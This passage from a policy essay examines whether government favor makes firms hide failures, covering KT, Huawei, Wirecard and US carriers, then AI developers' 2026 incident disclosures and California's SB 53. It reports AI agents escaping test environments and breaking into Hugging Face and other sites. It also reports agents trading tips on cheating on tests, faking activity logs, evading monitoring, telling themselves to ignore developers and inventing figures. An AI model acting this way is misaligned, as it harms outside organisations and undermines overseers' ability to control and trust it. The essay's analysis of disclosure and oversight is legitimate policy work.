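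The government does not seem to have spared KT, although the PIPC fined it about 0.9% of the relevant sales, compared with about 1.4% for SK Telecom. According to 박 (2026), *KT 과징금 부과율 0.9%…'매우 중대한 위반' 피했다*, KT's rate was lower because its breach was local and exposed less data, though the PIPC counted the stolen money against it. KT still paid more than 500 times as much per affected subscriber as SK Telecom did, because thieves took data on only 16,647 of its subscribers. The Asia Business Daily's *KT Liable for Penalty Fee Waiver Due to Security Lapses* reports that Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said sanctions had not differed by company.

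The penalties are a better explanation, because they gave all three carriers a reason to hide hacks. A company that failed to report a hack faced a fine of at most 30 million won, about $21,600, while SK Telecom's fine for the leak itself was about 4,500 times larger. The carriers were like the developer in the earlier example with invented numbers that would be badly hurt by publicity and faces almost no penalty for concealment. The privacy law also let regulators punish a company for destroying evidence during an investigation, but not for destroying it before one began.

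KT may also have received a smaller fine because logs were missing. The regulator could not establish what the hackers had done on 38 of the infected servers, and the fine covers only the femtocell breach.

One episode does look like official tolerance. South Korea's intelligence agency found that text message encryption did not work on some KT phones and alerted KT and the science ministry. The warning became public through data the agency gave a lawmaker, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *KT again in hot water with gov't*. The ministry may have had good reason to keep an unfixed flaw quiet, but KT's customers did not know that others might be able to read their messages.

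Comparing three companies can't rule out a smaller effect of state ties. KT has the closest ties and hid the most infected servers, as expected if favoritism discourages disclosure. But SK Telecom kept quiet for longer, about three years after its 2022 incident, and LG Uplus, which the state never owned, also destroyed potential evidence. Outsiders prompted most of these discoveries, so other failures at any of the three may remain unknown.

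South Korea has since raised its penalties. 이 (2026), in *해킹사고 반복되면 매출 3% 징벌적 과징금...10월부터*, describes fines of up to 3% of related sales, in force since October 2026, for companies that suffer repeated serious hacks or are grossly negligent. These fines punish being hacked more than staying silent, so a company that has already reported one hack may be more reluctant to report the next. The PIPC has also proposed fines for destroying evidence before an investigation and rewards for whistleblowers, which would make concealment riskier.

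### Huawei and its British inspectors

A government that protects a firm at home may be unable to protect it abroad. Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, says its employees own it, but Chinese state banks have offered its customers tens of billions of dollars in credit. Its equipment became central to British phone networks after BT, the former state monopoly, chose it as a supplier in 2005. British officials worried that China might use the equipment for spying, so in 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in England.

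Huawei paid for the center and employed its staff, but the staff held British security clearances and worked under the supervision of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded by creating an oversight board, chaired by a senior GCHQ official with a Huawei executive as deputy. Outside auditors checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the center. The board reported to the national security adviser, and from 2015 the government published its reports.

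In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain had contained the risks from Huawei's equipment, partly because inspectors could not confirm that the code they examined matched the software running in British networks. The 2019 report described serious defects in how Huawei wrote software. The code for one base station contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and an engineer might forget to fix any of the outdated copies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a part of GCHQ, did not believe that interference by the Chinese state had caused the defects, which looked like poor engineering.

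The reports had less effect than their tone might suggest. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the next report found little improvement. In January 2020 the British government allowed Huawei to stay in the less sensitive parts of 5G networks, with its share capped at 35%. That July it banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment and ordered carriers to remove what they had by the end of 2027. American sanctions prompted the ban, because they cut Huawei off from the chips it relied on and British officials could not vouch for the replacements.

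Still, Huawei, a state-backed firm, paid for inspections because it wanted to sell in Britain, and officials with no stake in its success published the embarrassing results. Other governments with enough purchasing power could demand the same of an American AI developer. The case's weakness is that nobody published similar reports on Huawei's European rivals, Ericsson and Nokia, so readers could not tell whether Huawei's software was worse or only better inspected.

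At home, the Chinese state has insisted on hearing about software flaws first. Since September 2021, it has required companies that learn of a security flaw in their products to tell the industry ministry within two days. That November, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that much of the internet uses, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain it. Because the business had not informed the ministry promptly, the ministry suspended their information-sharing partnership for six months. The engineer had followed security researchers' usual practice of telling whoever can fix the problem.

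### American carriers and the government's secrets

American carriers are private, but they do secret work for the government. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, some of them helped the National Security Agency collect Americans' communications without court warrants. *The New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005, and customers sued AT&T, Verizon and others. In July 2008 Congress gave the carriers immunity. A court had to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified either that the president had authorized the help and officials had told the carrier it was lawful, or that the carrier had never helped. The certification could stay secret, so customers could not tell from a dismissal whether their carrier had helped.

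A federal judge dismissed dozens of suits against the carriers in 2009, and an appeals court upheld most of that decision in 2011. The immunity protected carriers for doing what the government asked, not for safety failures. But the dismissals ended suits that might have forced the carriers to hand over documents. No study has tested whether the experience made carriers more secretive about anything else.

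Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese government, broke into at least nine American telecom companies. The hackers reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps and listened to some calls by people in politics. The public learned of the breaches from the *Wall Street Journal* in autumn 2024. That December, NBC News reported that the hackers had taken the call records of more than a million people, mostly around Washington, and that the carriers had not told most of them.

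AT&T and Verizon said at the end of 2024 that they had secured their networks. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted evidence, so she asked Mandiant, a cybersecurity company owned by Google, for its security assessments of the two carriers. In February 2026 she said that Mandiant had refused, apparently on the carriers' instructions, and asked for the chief executives of AT&T and Verizon to testify. A detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers if it leaked, so a company without government protection might have refused too.

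Parts of the government also made it harder to find out what had happened. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, an official panel that was investigating the intrusions. Senator Ron Wyden held up the president's nominee to lead the federal cybersecurity agency because the agency would not release a 2022 report on weaknesses in phone networks.

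Days before the change of administration, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, ruled that a 1994 wiretap law required them to secure their networks. It also proposed making them certify every year that they had a security plan. Industry groups asked the FCC to reverse the ruling, and in November 2025 it did, by two votes to one. The majority called the ruling unlawful and ineffective and pointed to improvements that carriers had agreed to make voluntarily.

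This is leniency toward an industry the government relies on, but its effect on disclosure is easy to overstate. The ruling concerned security and would not have required carriers to publish anything. Separate FCC rules, which a federal appeals court upheld in August 2025, still require carriers to notify the government, and in many cases customers, after a breach of customer data.

A different hack is a clearer example of permitted secrecy. In April 2024, AT&T learned that thieves had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. Listed companies normally must disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, but the Justice Department can allow a delay for national security or public safety. It did so twice, and AT&T told the public in July. The delay was legal and investigators may have needed it, but customers went almost three months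 without knowing that criminals had records of whom they had called.

### Wirecard and the regulator that defended it

Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, was one of Germany's few large technology firms, though the government owned no part of it. In 2018 Wirecard replaced Commerzbank, a major lender, in the main German share index. In January 2019 the *Financial Times* began to report evidence of false accounting at its Asian offices.

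BaFin, the German financial regulator, responded in February by banning new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, which it had never done for a single company. It said it wanted to protect market confidence, and it relied partly on an allegation from Wirecard's side that journalists were trying to blackmail the company. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two *Financial Times* reporters and several investors on suspicion of market manipulation. That September, on a trip to Beijing, Chancellor Angela Merkel raised Wirecard's plans to enter the Chinese market.

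In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that 1.9 billion euros on its books probably did not exist, and it collapsed within days. Prosecutors dropped the case against the Financial Times reporters who had investigated the company, and the head of BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, lost his job.

BaFin's actions made it riskier for outsiders to look for Wirecard's fraud, which lowered the chance of discovery. They did not cause the fraud, which began years earlier. Officials did not have to favor Wirecard deliberately, since those who already believed in the company found it easier to suspect its critics. Favoritism also does not fully explain BaFin's error, because the regulator thought it had authority over Wirecard's bank but not over the whole group.

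### Studies of politically connected firms

Journalists and investigators choose cases like KT, Huawei and Wirecard because something dramatic came to light. Such cases show how protection can make firms less open, but not how often it does. Statistical studies cover many more firms, but most examine personal ties to politicians, which are narrower than a national champion's relationship with its government.

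In a 2011 paper, Paul Chaney, Mara Faccio and David Parsley compared several thousand listed companies in 19 countries. They called a company connected if a large shareholder or top executive was a member of parliament, a minister or a head of state, or was close to one. They measured how closely companies' reported profits tracked the cash they received. Connected companies' reported profits were significantly less reliable than those of similar unconnected companies, and the companies with the strongest ties had the least reliable profits.

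Unconnected companies with unreliable profit figures paid more to borrow, but connected ones did not. This resembles Nguyen's finding, described in the previous section, that depositors react less to poor reporting at the largest banks. Poor accounts can also come from carelessness, and companies whose finances are already messy may seek out politicians.

Joseph Piotroski, T.J. Wong and Tianyu Zhang looked more directly for withheld bad news in a 2015 study of Chinese listed companies. They studied the periods around national congresses of the Communist Party and promotions of senior provincial politicians, when bad news would embarrass officials. If companies hold back bad news until after such an event, their share prices should have fewer sudden drops before it and more afterwards.

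The data showed this pattern, which was strongest in the three months before an event and among companies with closer political ties. Newspapers also published fewer articles about the affected companies before the event. The study can't establish whether companies, officials or newspapers suppressed the news, but the timing is hard to explain without suppression. It suggests that political pressure can delay bad news without hiding it permanently.

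In a 2015 paper, Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied workplace deaths, a more direct measure of safety failures than share prices, at listed Chinese companies in dangerous industries. They treated a company as connected if its senior managers had held high government posts. Workers at connected companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at other companies. The gap also appeared when Fisman and Wang followed the same company over time, so it does not just reflect connected companies doing riskier work.

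Inspectors recorded fewer major safety violations at politically connected companies than at others in years without a fatal accident, but the same number in years with one. After a fatal accident, connected companies' share prices fell and their well-connected executives tended to leave. Political ties therefore seem to have helped companies avoid safety rules before an accident, but not escape the consequences once deaths came to light. If connected companies were also better at hiding deaths, the true gap between them and other companies would be even larger.

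The gap was smaller in provinces where officials had to meet safety targets to win promotion, which suggests that the harm depends on what the government rewards. But such targets also give officials a reason to hide failures. From 2004 the central government set each province a ceiling for accidental deaths, and officials who exceeded it could lose their chance of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017) found that reported deaths fell just under the ceilings far more often than expected by chance, which suggests that officials were adjusting the numbers.

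## How have the favored AI firms disclosed their failures so far?

AI developers have had far less time than Boeing or KT to build a record of admitting or hiding failures. Most of the useful cases date from May 2026 or later, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) began accessing external computers during training and testing.

The last column of the table measures the time between the firm finding out about a failure and the public finding out. Only this delay shows how willing the firm was to disclose. The time a firm takes to notice a failure reflects its monitoring instead, and a firm that needs two months has poor monitoring.

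| Failure | When it happened | When the firm knew | Whom it told privately | Who told the public first | Delay after the firm knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: Grok chatbot posts antisemitic messages on X | July 8, 2025 | Same day | No one: the posts were public | Users, at once | None; xAI explained the cause four days later |
| Anthropic: hackers use Claude in a spying campaign | September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Victims and authorities | Anthropic, November 13, 2025 | About two months |
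| OpenAI: six smaller cases of models disobeying or deceiving | October 2025 onward | In the six months before the report, by its account | Not known | OpenAI, September 16, 2026 | Up to six months |
| OpenAI: agents take over an internal software server | May to July 4, 2026 | July 4 | The software's maker | OpenAI, August 5 | About a month |
| OpenAI: agents fill a German wiki with messages | Around May 2026 | Weeks before September 4, according to staff | EU AI Office, on an undisclosed date | Outside researchers and Reuters, September 4 | Weeks |
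| OpenAI: agents break into Hugging Face | From July 11, 2026 | July 20 | Hugging Face, EU authorities | Hugging Face, July 16, without knowing who was responsible | One day; OpenAI named itself on July 21 |
| Anthropic: model files 20 visa applications | May and August 2026 | By early October | US government | Anthropic, October | Not known |
| Anthropic: model sends police a false tip | July 2026 | Late September | Philadelphia police | Anthropic, early October | Two weeks or less |

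### Hugging Face and the weeks before it

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had broken into its systems, but it did not know who had sent them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that day without realizing that the agents were its own, according to a timeline that Willison (2026) pieced together in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On July 19, OpenAI worked out that agents in its tests had got into its own research computers, and it began canceling the credentials they had taken. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some as well. Hugging Face had already done so because the intruders had used them, and OpenAI realized only then that the intruders were its own agents.

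OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21, within a day of learning that it was responsible. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* emphasizes the time between the intrusion and the confirmation, but OpenAI did not know of its role for nine of those ten days. Hugging Face, which as the victim had less to fear from publicity, announced the intrusion five days after it began.

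The statement was quick but incomplete. OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity, which was true of its own network, but did not explain that the canceled credentials had revealed the connection. It also left out two earlier warnings. In May, agents had begun leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplies software packages, and by early July they had taken control of the server and caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages, repaired the flaw and told the software's maker. The public learned of these incidents at Black Hat on August 5, and in more detail from a technical report, which *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026) covered on August 26. In the report, OpenAI also conceded that safeguards it already used on its public products would have flagged the intrusion as unsafe.

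First accounts of an intrusion are often wrong or partial, even when the firm has no reason to hide anything. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face revised its own account several times. The company published a fuller reconstruction on July 27, later changed its reported length of the attack, and on July 30 corrected what it had written about other companies' involvement. OpenAI also added facts as it found them, disclosing on July 28 that its models had used other people's accounts on several outside services. This explanation is less convincing for the server takeover, because OpenAI had dealt with it before the intrusion into Hugging Face began.

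### The German wiki

The wiki case is the best evidence that a favored developer kept quiet about a failure it knew of. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. The agents had been trading tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents used the wiki for roughly two months, and *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) dates the episode to May.

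The researchers and Reuters published on September 4. OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day and agreed that the public needed more transparency about such events (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they knew about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, and a spokesperson added that the legal team had not discouraged an investigation, but neither denial addressed the accusation against executives. Nolan notes that OpenAI did not reveal when it had learned of the agents' activity.

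OpenAI said in its defense that it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and that neither it nor the industry had a clear standard for reporting such cases. It had handled the Hugging Face attack under the ordinary procedure for security breaches. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) accepts the distinction, since the attack harmed another company's security while the wiki looked to OpenAI like a research finding. But it points out that OpenAI had already signed a European code with reporting deadlines. That code does not clearly cover a disused site filled with agents' messages. The categories in OpenAI's own *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, are "serious incidents" and "critical safety incidents", and they also fit the wiki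 poorly.

Without a reporting standard, OpenAI might have been unsure whether it had to report the wiki incident, but that does not explain why it didn't do so voluntarily. The agents had acted outside their limits on someone else's website two months before a similar group of agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI had spent August explaining that attack to the public.

OpenAI also had a direct opportunity to mention the wiki when two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether the company knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, OpenAI refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki, but would not say when it arrived. If OpenAI reported before September 4, it told a regulator in confidence while leaving the public uninformed, as the firm with a valuable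 status does in the earlier example with invented numbers. If it reported afterwards, the researchers probably forced both disclosures.

### Anthropic's misdirected forms and false tip

In October, Anthropic disclosed that its model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications, some in May and the rest in August. Hoefer reports that Anthropic told the government about them itself. The model also sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. The police complained that Anthropic had taken about two months to detect and report the tip.

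Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew. Once it did, it told the police and the public within about two weeks, much sooner than OpenAI spoke about its server or the wiki. Neither the police nor the State Department seems to have traced the submissions to Anthropic before it came forward, so the company might have been able to keep the incident secret. But it had to tell the police that the tip was false, and they were unlikely to keep the story private for long.

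In October, the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. So a regulator with no stake in either company's success put the same questions to OpenAI, which Washington favors, and Anthropic, which is fighting the Pentagon in court.

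### OpenAI's framework and the backlog of incidents

On September 16, eleven days after promising a disclosure framework, OpenAI published one along with six new safety incidents. Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams, who sort it by how much investigation it needs. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, will take longer. An employee whose managers decide against publishing a case can appeal to senior leaders, but not outside the company.

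The six cases were minor compared with the Hugging Face incident. An unreleased model wrote notes telling itself to ignore its developers' messages. Another searched for other people's leaked passwords and invented earnings figures when it couldn't find real ones. Agents working together put a workbook on a public website despite instructions to use only local files. Outsiders would probably never have found most of these cases, so OpenAI would have risked almost nothing by keeping quiet. By disclosing them, it behaved better than the simple theory predicts.

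The timing of OpenAI's disclosure and the age of the cases make it look less generous. OpenAI published the cases twelve days after outsiders exposed the wiki, when a reputation for secrecy had become damaging. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes them as behavior the company had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, eleven months before publication. If both are right, OpenAI took at least about five months to notice it.

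Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. In some, models had escaped from test environments or tried to avoid monitoring. Many of the incidents had not become public, and the article's unnamed sources expected the number of incidents to grow.

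This figure does not mean that the companies hid tens of thousands of safety failures. Some of the incidents came from tests in which engineers deliberately provoked the model, many were attempts that a barrier stopped, and most are not known to have harmed anyone. The companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and a 2% incident rate over a million tests produces 20,000 incidents. Anthropic publishes some of this information as rates. Its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs, in tests it could not complete any other way. A rate like this is more informative to customers than a list of selected incidents, but it does not cover the few attempts that succeeded outside the laboratory.

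In a more serious disclosure in September, OpenAI and outside researchers reported that the company's agents had posted 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. The agents had also tried to hack other sites, some run by the US government. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and Altman admitted that its review had moved more slowly than he wanted. But OpenAI remained selective about formal reports. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had not filed one about an incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) acknowledges that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

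### Secrets the government shared

Some of the secrecy in 2026 suited the government as well as the firms. On August 5, the day of OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration and the companies were developing confidential safety measures. Lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as ad hoc, while the companies proposed ideas that would keep their federal contracts going.

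That detail connects favoritism to the firms' handling of failures more directly than anything else in their record. As the theory predicted for government contracts, the companies had a reason to reassure their official customers quickly and privately. Keeping a safeguard's details secret can be sensible, because they would help anyone trying to defeat it. But private customers, who use the same models, could not judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

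On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, are withholding their methods, and see no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, agreed that there was no immediate threat and confirmed that the discovery was new and concerned algorithms in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

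*The New York Times* reported the same month that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (relayed by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, December 2026). In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. An outsider can't tell from this whether they refused the NSA's request, accepted it quietly or were still discussing it.

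The findings are weaknesses in other people's algorithms, and neither company described a model acting outside its limits, so they are not safety failures. Withholding the details is easy to defend while banks and websites still depend on those algorithms. Nobody was using HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures, when Anthropic published an attack on it in July, and its designers withdrew it the next day. This difference could explain why the companies revealed less in December, even without government pressure.

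Still, the case shows how a state can want a secret kept for its own reasons. The NSA both protects American networks and breaks foreign codes, and an unrepaired weakness is useful for the second job. Cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, since nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a developer's agent ever causes a safety failure involving such a weakness, both the firm and the agency may prefer to keep it from the public.

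### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees are one of the main ways outsiders learn of hidden failures, as the wiki case shows. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

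The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

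OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against anyone who raises concerns in good faith. Whether the company followed the policy depends on what the researchers shared and how, which neither side has fully made public. A company can have good reason to stop employees from passing on confidential information, even to an evaluator it has hired, but it can also use such a rule to remove people who tell evaluators too much.

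The dismissals did not end METR's access. On October 22 METR published a critical report on OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and in November OpenAI named METR as one of four outside assessors that would work inside the company. But staff will have noticed the dismissals, and fear among employees makes a hidden failure less likely to come out, which weakens the company's incentive to disclose it. No public evidence connects the dismissals to the government, although they came ten days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord.

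### Does standing with the government make a difference?

If state favoritism makes firms less open, we would expect OpenAI, Google and xAI to have disclosed less than Anthropic did during its dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI and Anthropic fit this prediction, since outsiders exposed OpenAI's most embarrassing omission, while Anthropic announced its own failures in October. Anthropic arguably had more reason to keep quiet, because it had just lost its appeal against the Pentagon's designation and one of its models had been sending forms to the State Department.

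Anthropic was fairly open before it lost favor, however. In November 2025, four months after winning its Pentagon agreement, it revealed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. It had detected the campaign in mid-September, about two months earlier. That delay was longer than the one for the Philadelphia tip, which fits the hypothesis. But the cases are too different for the comparison to mean much, since a state's hackers take longer to investigate than one false message.

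In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work. Executives told employees that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer data. *The New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024. Although this was a security breach and not a failure of an AI system, it suggests that OpenAI was already in the habit of keeping awkward news inside the company before it had contracts with the Defense Department.

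Google took nearly two months to disclose Gemini's hacking, longer than OpenAI took after the Hugging Face attack and about as long as Anthropic took after the spying campaign. Both Google and Anthropic had Pentagon agreements at the time. xAI's record offers little evidence, because its best-known failures happened in front of its users. When Grok praised Hitler on X in July 2025, xAI could have concealed only the cause, which it attributed four days later to a faulty update. The Defense Department announced its agreement with xAI two days after that explanation.

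A favored firm has the most reason to hide a failure if officials punish firms for embarrassing ones. But xAI did not lose its agreement over Grok's posts, and OpenAI was still welcome at the White House two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. There is no public sign that any of these firms lost a federal contract for admitting a safety failure; Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about something else. If executives have noticed this, they should worry less about losing favor than the theory's imaginary developer, which had a valuable status to lose. Officials may be less forgiving when the failure is in a system the military uses.

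Chinese developers are harder to judge. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database containing users' conversations open on the internet. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it, but the public learned of the exposure from Wiz. At the end of December 2025, researchers connected with Alibaba voluntarily disclosed that an agent they were training had used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency without instructions, but they did so in a long technical paper that few journalists read until the following March. Chinese developers have announced fewer breakouts than American ones, which could reflect weaker agents, less testing, less monitoring or more secrecy, and outsiders can't tell which.

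These few cases show that state favor does not stop a firm from disclosing a serious failure, because OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face incident within a day of learning of it. They are also good evidence that a favored firm will stay silent for weeks about a less serious failure. They cannot show that favor caused the silence, because the comparison covers only six developers, four of them with a single case each, and the failures differ as much as the firms do. Nobody knows how many failures each firm has left undisclosed.

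### Before and after the accord

The September 29 accord may not be a cleaner test, even though the same firms signed it on the same day. The public learned of most of OpenAI's failures in the ten weeks before it, between the Hugging Face attack and the leaked images. In the ten weeks after it, Anthropic disclosed its visa forms and police tip, and the Super Intelligence Force responded by demanding that developers report incidents immediately.

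The Force's demand should produce more confidential reports but not necessarily more public disclosure. Hoefer reports that the Force has put Emil Michael of the Pentagon in charge of designing the channel companies will use to report breaches, so reports about a supplier's failures may go to a department that buys from it. If public disclosures decline during 2027, only the government would know whether the cause could be better safeguards or a switch to private reports.

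Ten weeks is also too short for a comparison. Judging by past disclosures, a failure in October might not become public until December or later. Anthropic made its disclosures soon after the accord, but it had detected the police tip in late September, around when its chief executive signed.

### Other explanations for what the firms disclosed

Exposure by outsiders explains when OpenAI disclosed its failures better than its standing with the government does. The company admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack five days after Hugging Face announced it, confirmed the wiki a day after Reuters and the researchers described it, and published its framework and six further cases less than two weeks later. Each step followed outside pressure. OpenAI described the server takeover at a security conference two weeks after admitting the Hugging Face attack, when specialists were already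 asking how the agents had got out. Anthropic faced no comparable exposure in October, although by then it had seen how the wiki affected OpenAI.

State law explains much less, because California defines a reportable incident so narrowly. Nolan quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, making a similar point about OpenAI's wiki. European law had more effect, at least on confidential reports, since OpenAI told the Commission about both Hugging Face and the wiki.

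Anthropic's stock-market listing is a more serious rival explanation. It filed to sell shares in October and sold them in November, and a company preparing a prospectus has lawyers searching for anything it should warn investors about. Admitting the visa forms before the sale was safer than having a journalist find them afterward. The same motive applied to some extent to OpenAI, which investors also expected to list. But Google has been listed since 2004 and still did not quickly disclose what Gemini had done.

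ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes experts and former officials who think the two companies warned about dangerous AI partly to win investors and shape regulation. Warning about future dangers is different from admitting a particular failure, and may even distract from it. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues in the report that talk of human extinction pushes aside existing risks. Trump had dismissed such warnings as a hoax, so the companies were at least willing to contradict him on the general danger.

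Outside evaluators make it harder for a firm to be vague about a failure. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's agreement. In August 2026 METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic has also hired an outside organization to study its models' behavior, and in October it gave six METR staff access much like its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask its assessors to delay publication. Both companies invited the evaluators in, which firms hiding a great deal would be less likely to do, so it is hard to tell whether the evaluators made the firms more open or the firms were already inclined to be.

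Better detection may account for most of the increase in disclosures during the autumn. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports that when METR and Redwood researchers began testing OpenAI's monitoring in the summer, the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. A company that starts looking will find more failures and may publish more of them without becoming more open. The delay between discovery and disclosure would measure openness better than the number of reports, but OpenAI has not provided the date needed to calculate it for the wiki.

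## Which reporting rules still work when the government wants the firm to succeed?

A government that wants a company to succeed can weaken a reporting rule without repealing it. It can define reportable events narrowly, send the reports to an office that depends on the company, excuse the company from reporting, or keep what it learns secret. So it helps to check a rule's triggers, recipient, waivers and publication requirements, and also who besides the firm could discover the event. Outside discovery matters most when officials are friendly to the firm, because a firm gains little by hiding something that researchers or victims will find anyway.

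### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

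Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers) without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, with the same result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
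- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena applied this definition to the attack on Hugging Face and concluded that OpenAI may not have had to report it (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). The attack injured nobody, so it could qualify only as deception. The agents bypassed their restrictions, but public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide it. METR later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception. The incident must also show a greater risk of catastrophe, which is the hardest condition to meet because the attack did limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can tell whether an incident meets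 such conditions without investigating it, and reports are meant to provide the information an investigation needs.

Jonathan Snow, a state official at Cal OES, was more definite, testifying at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

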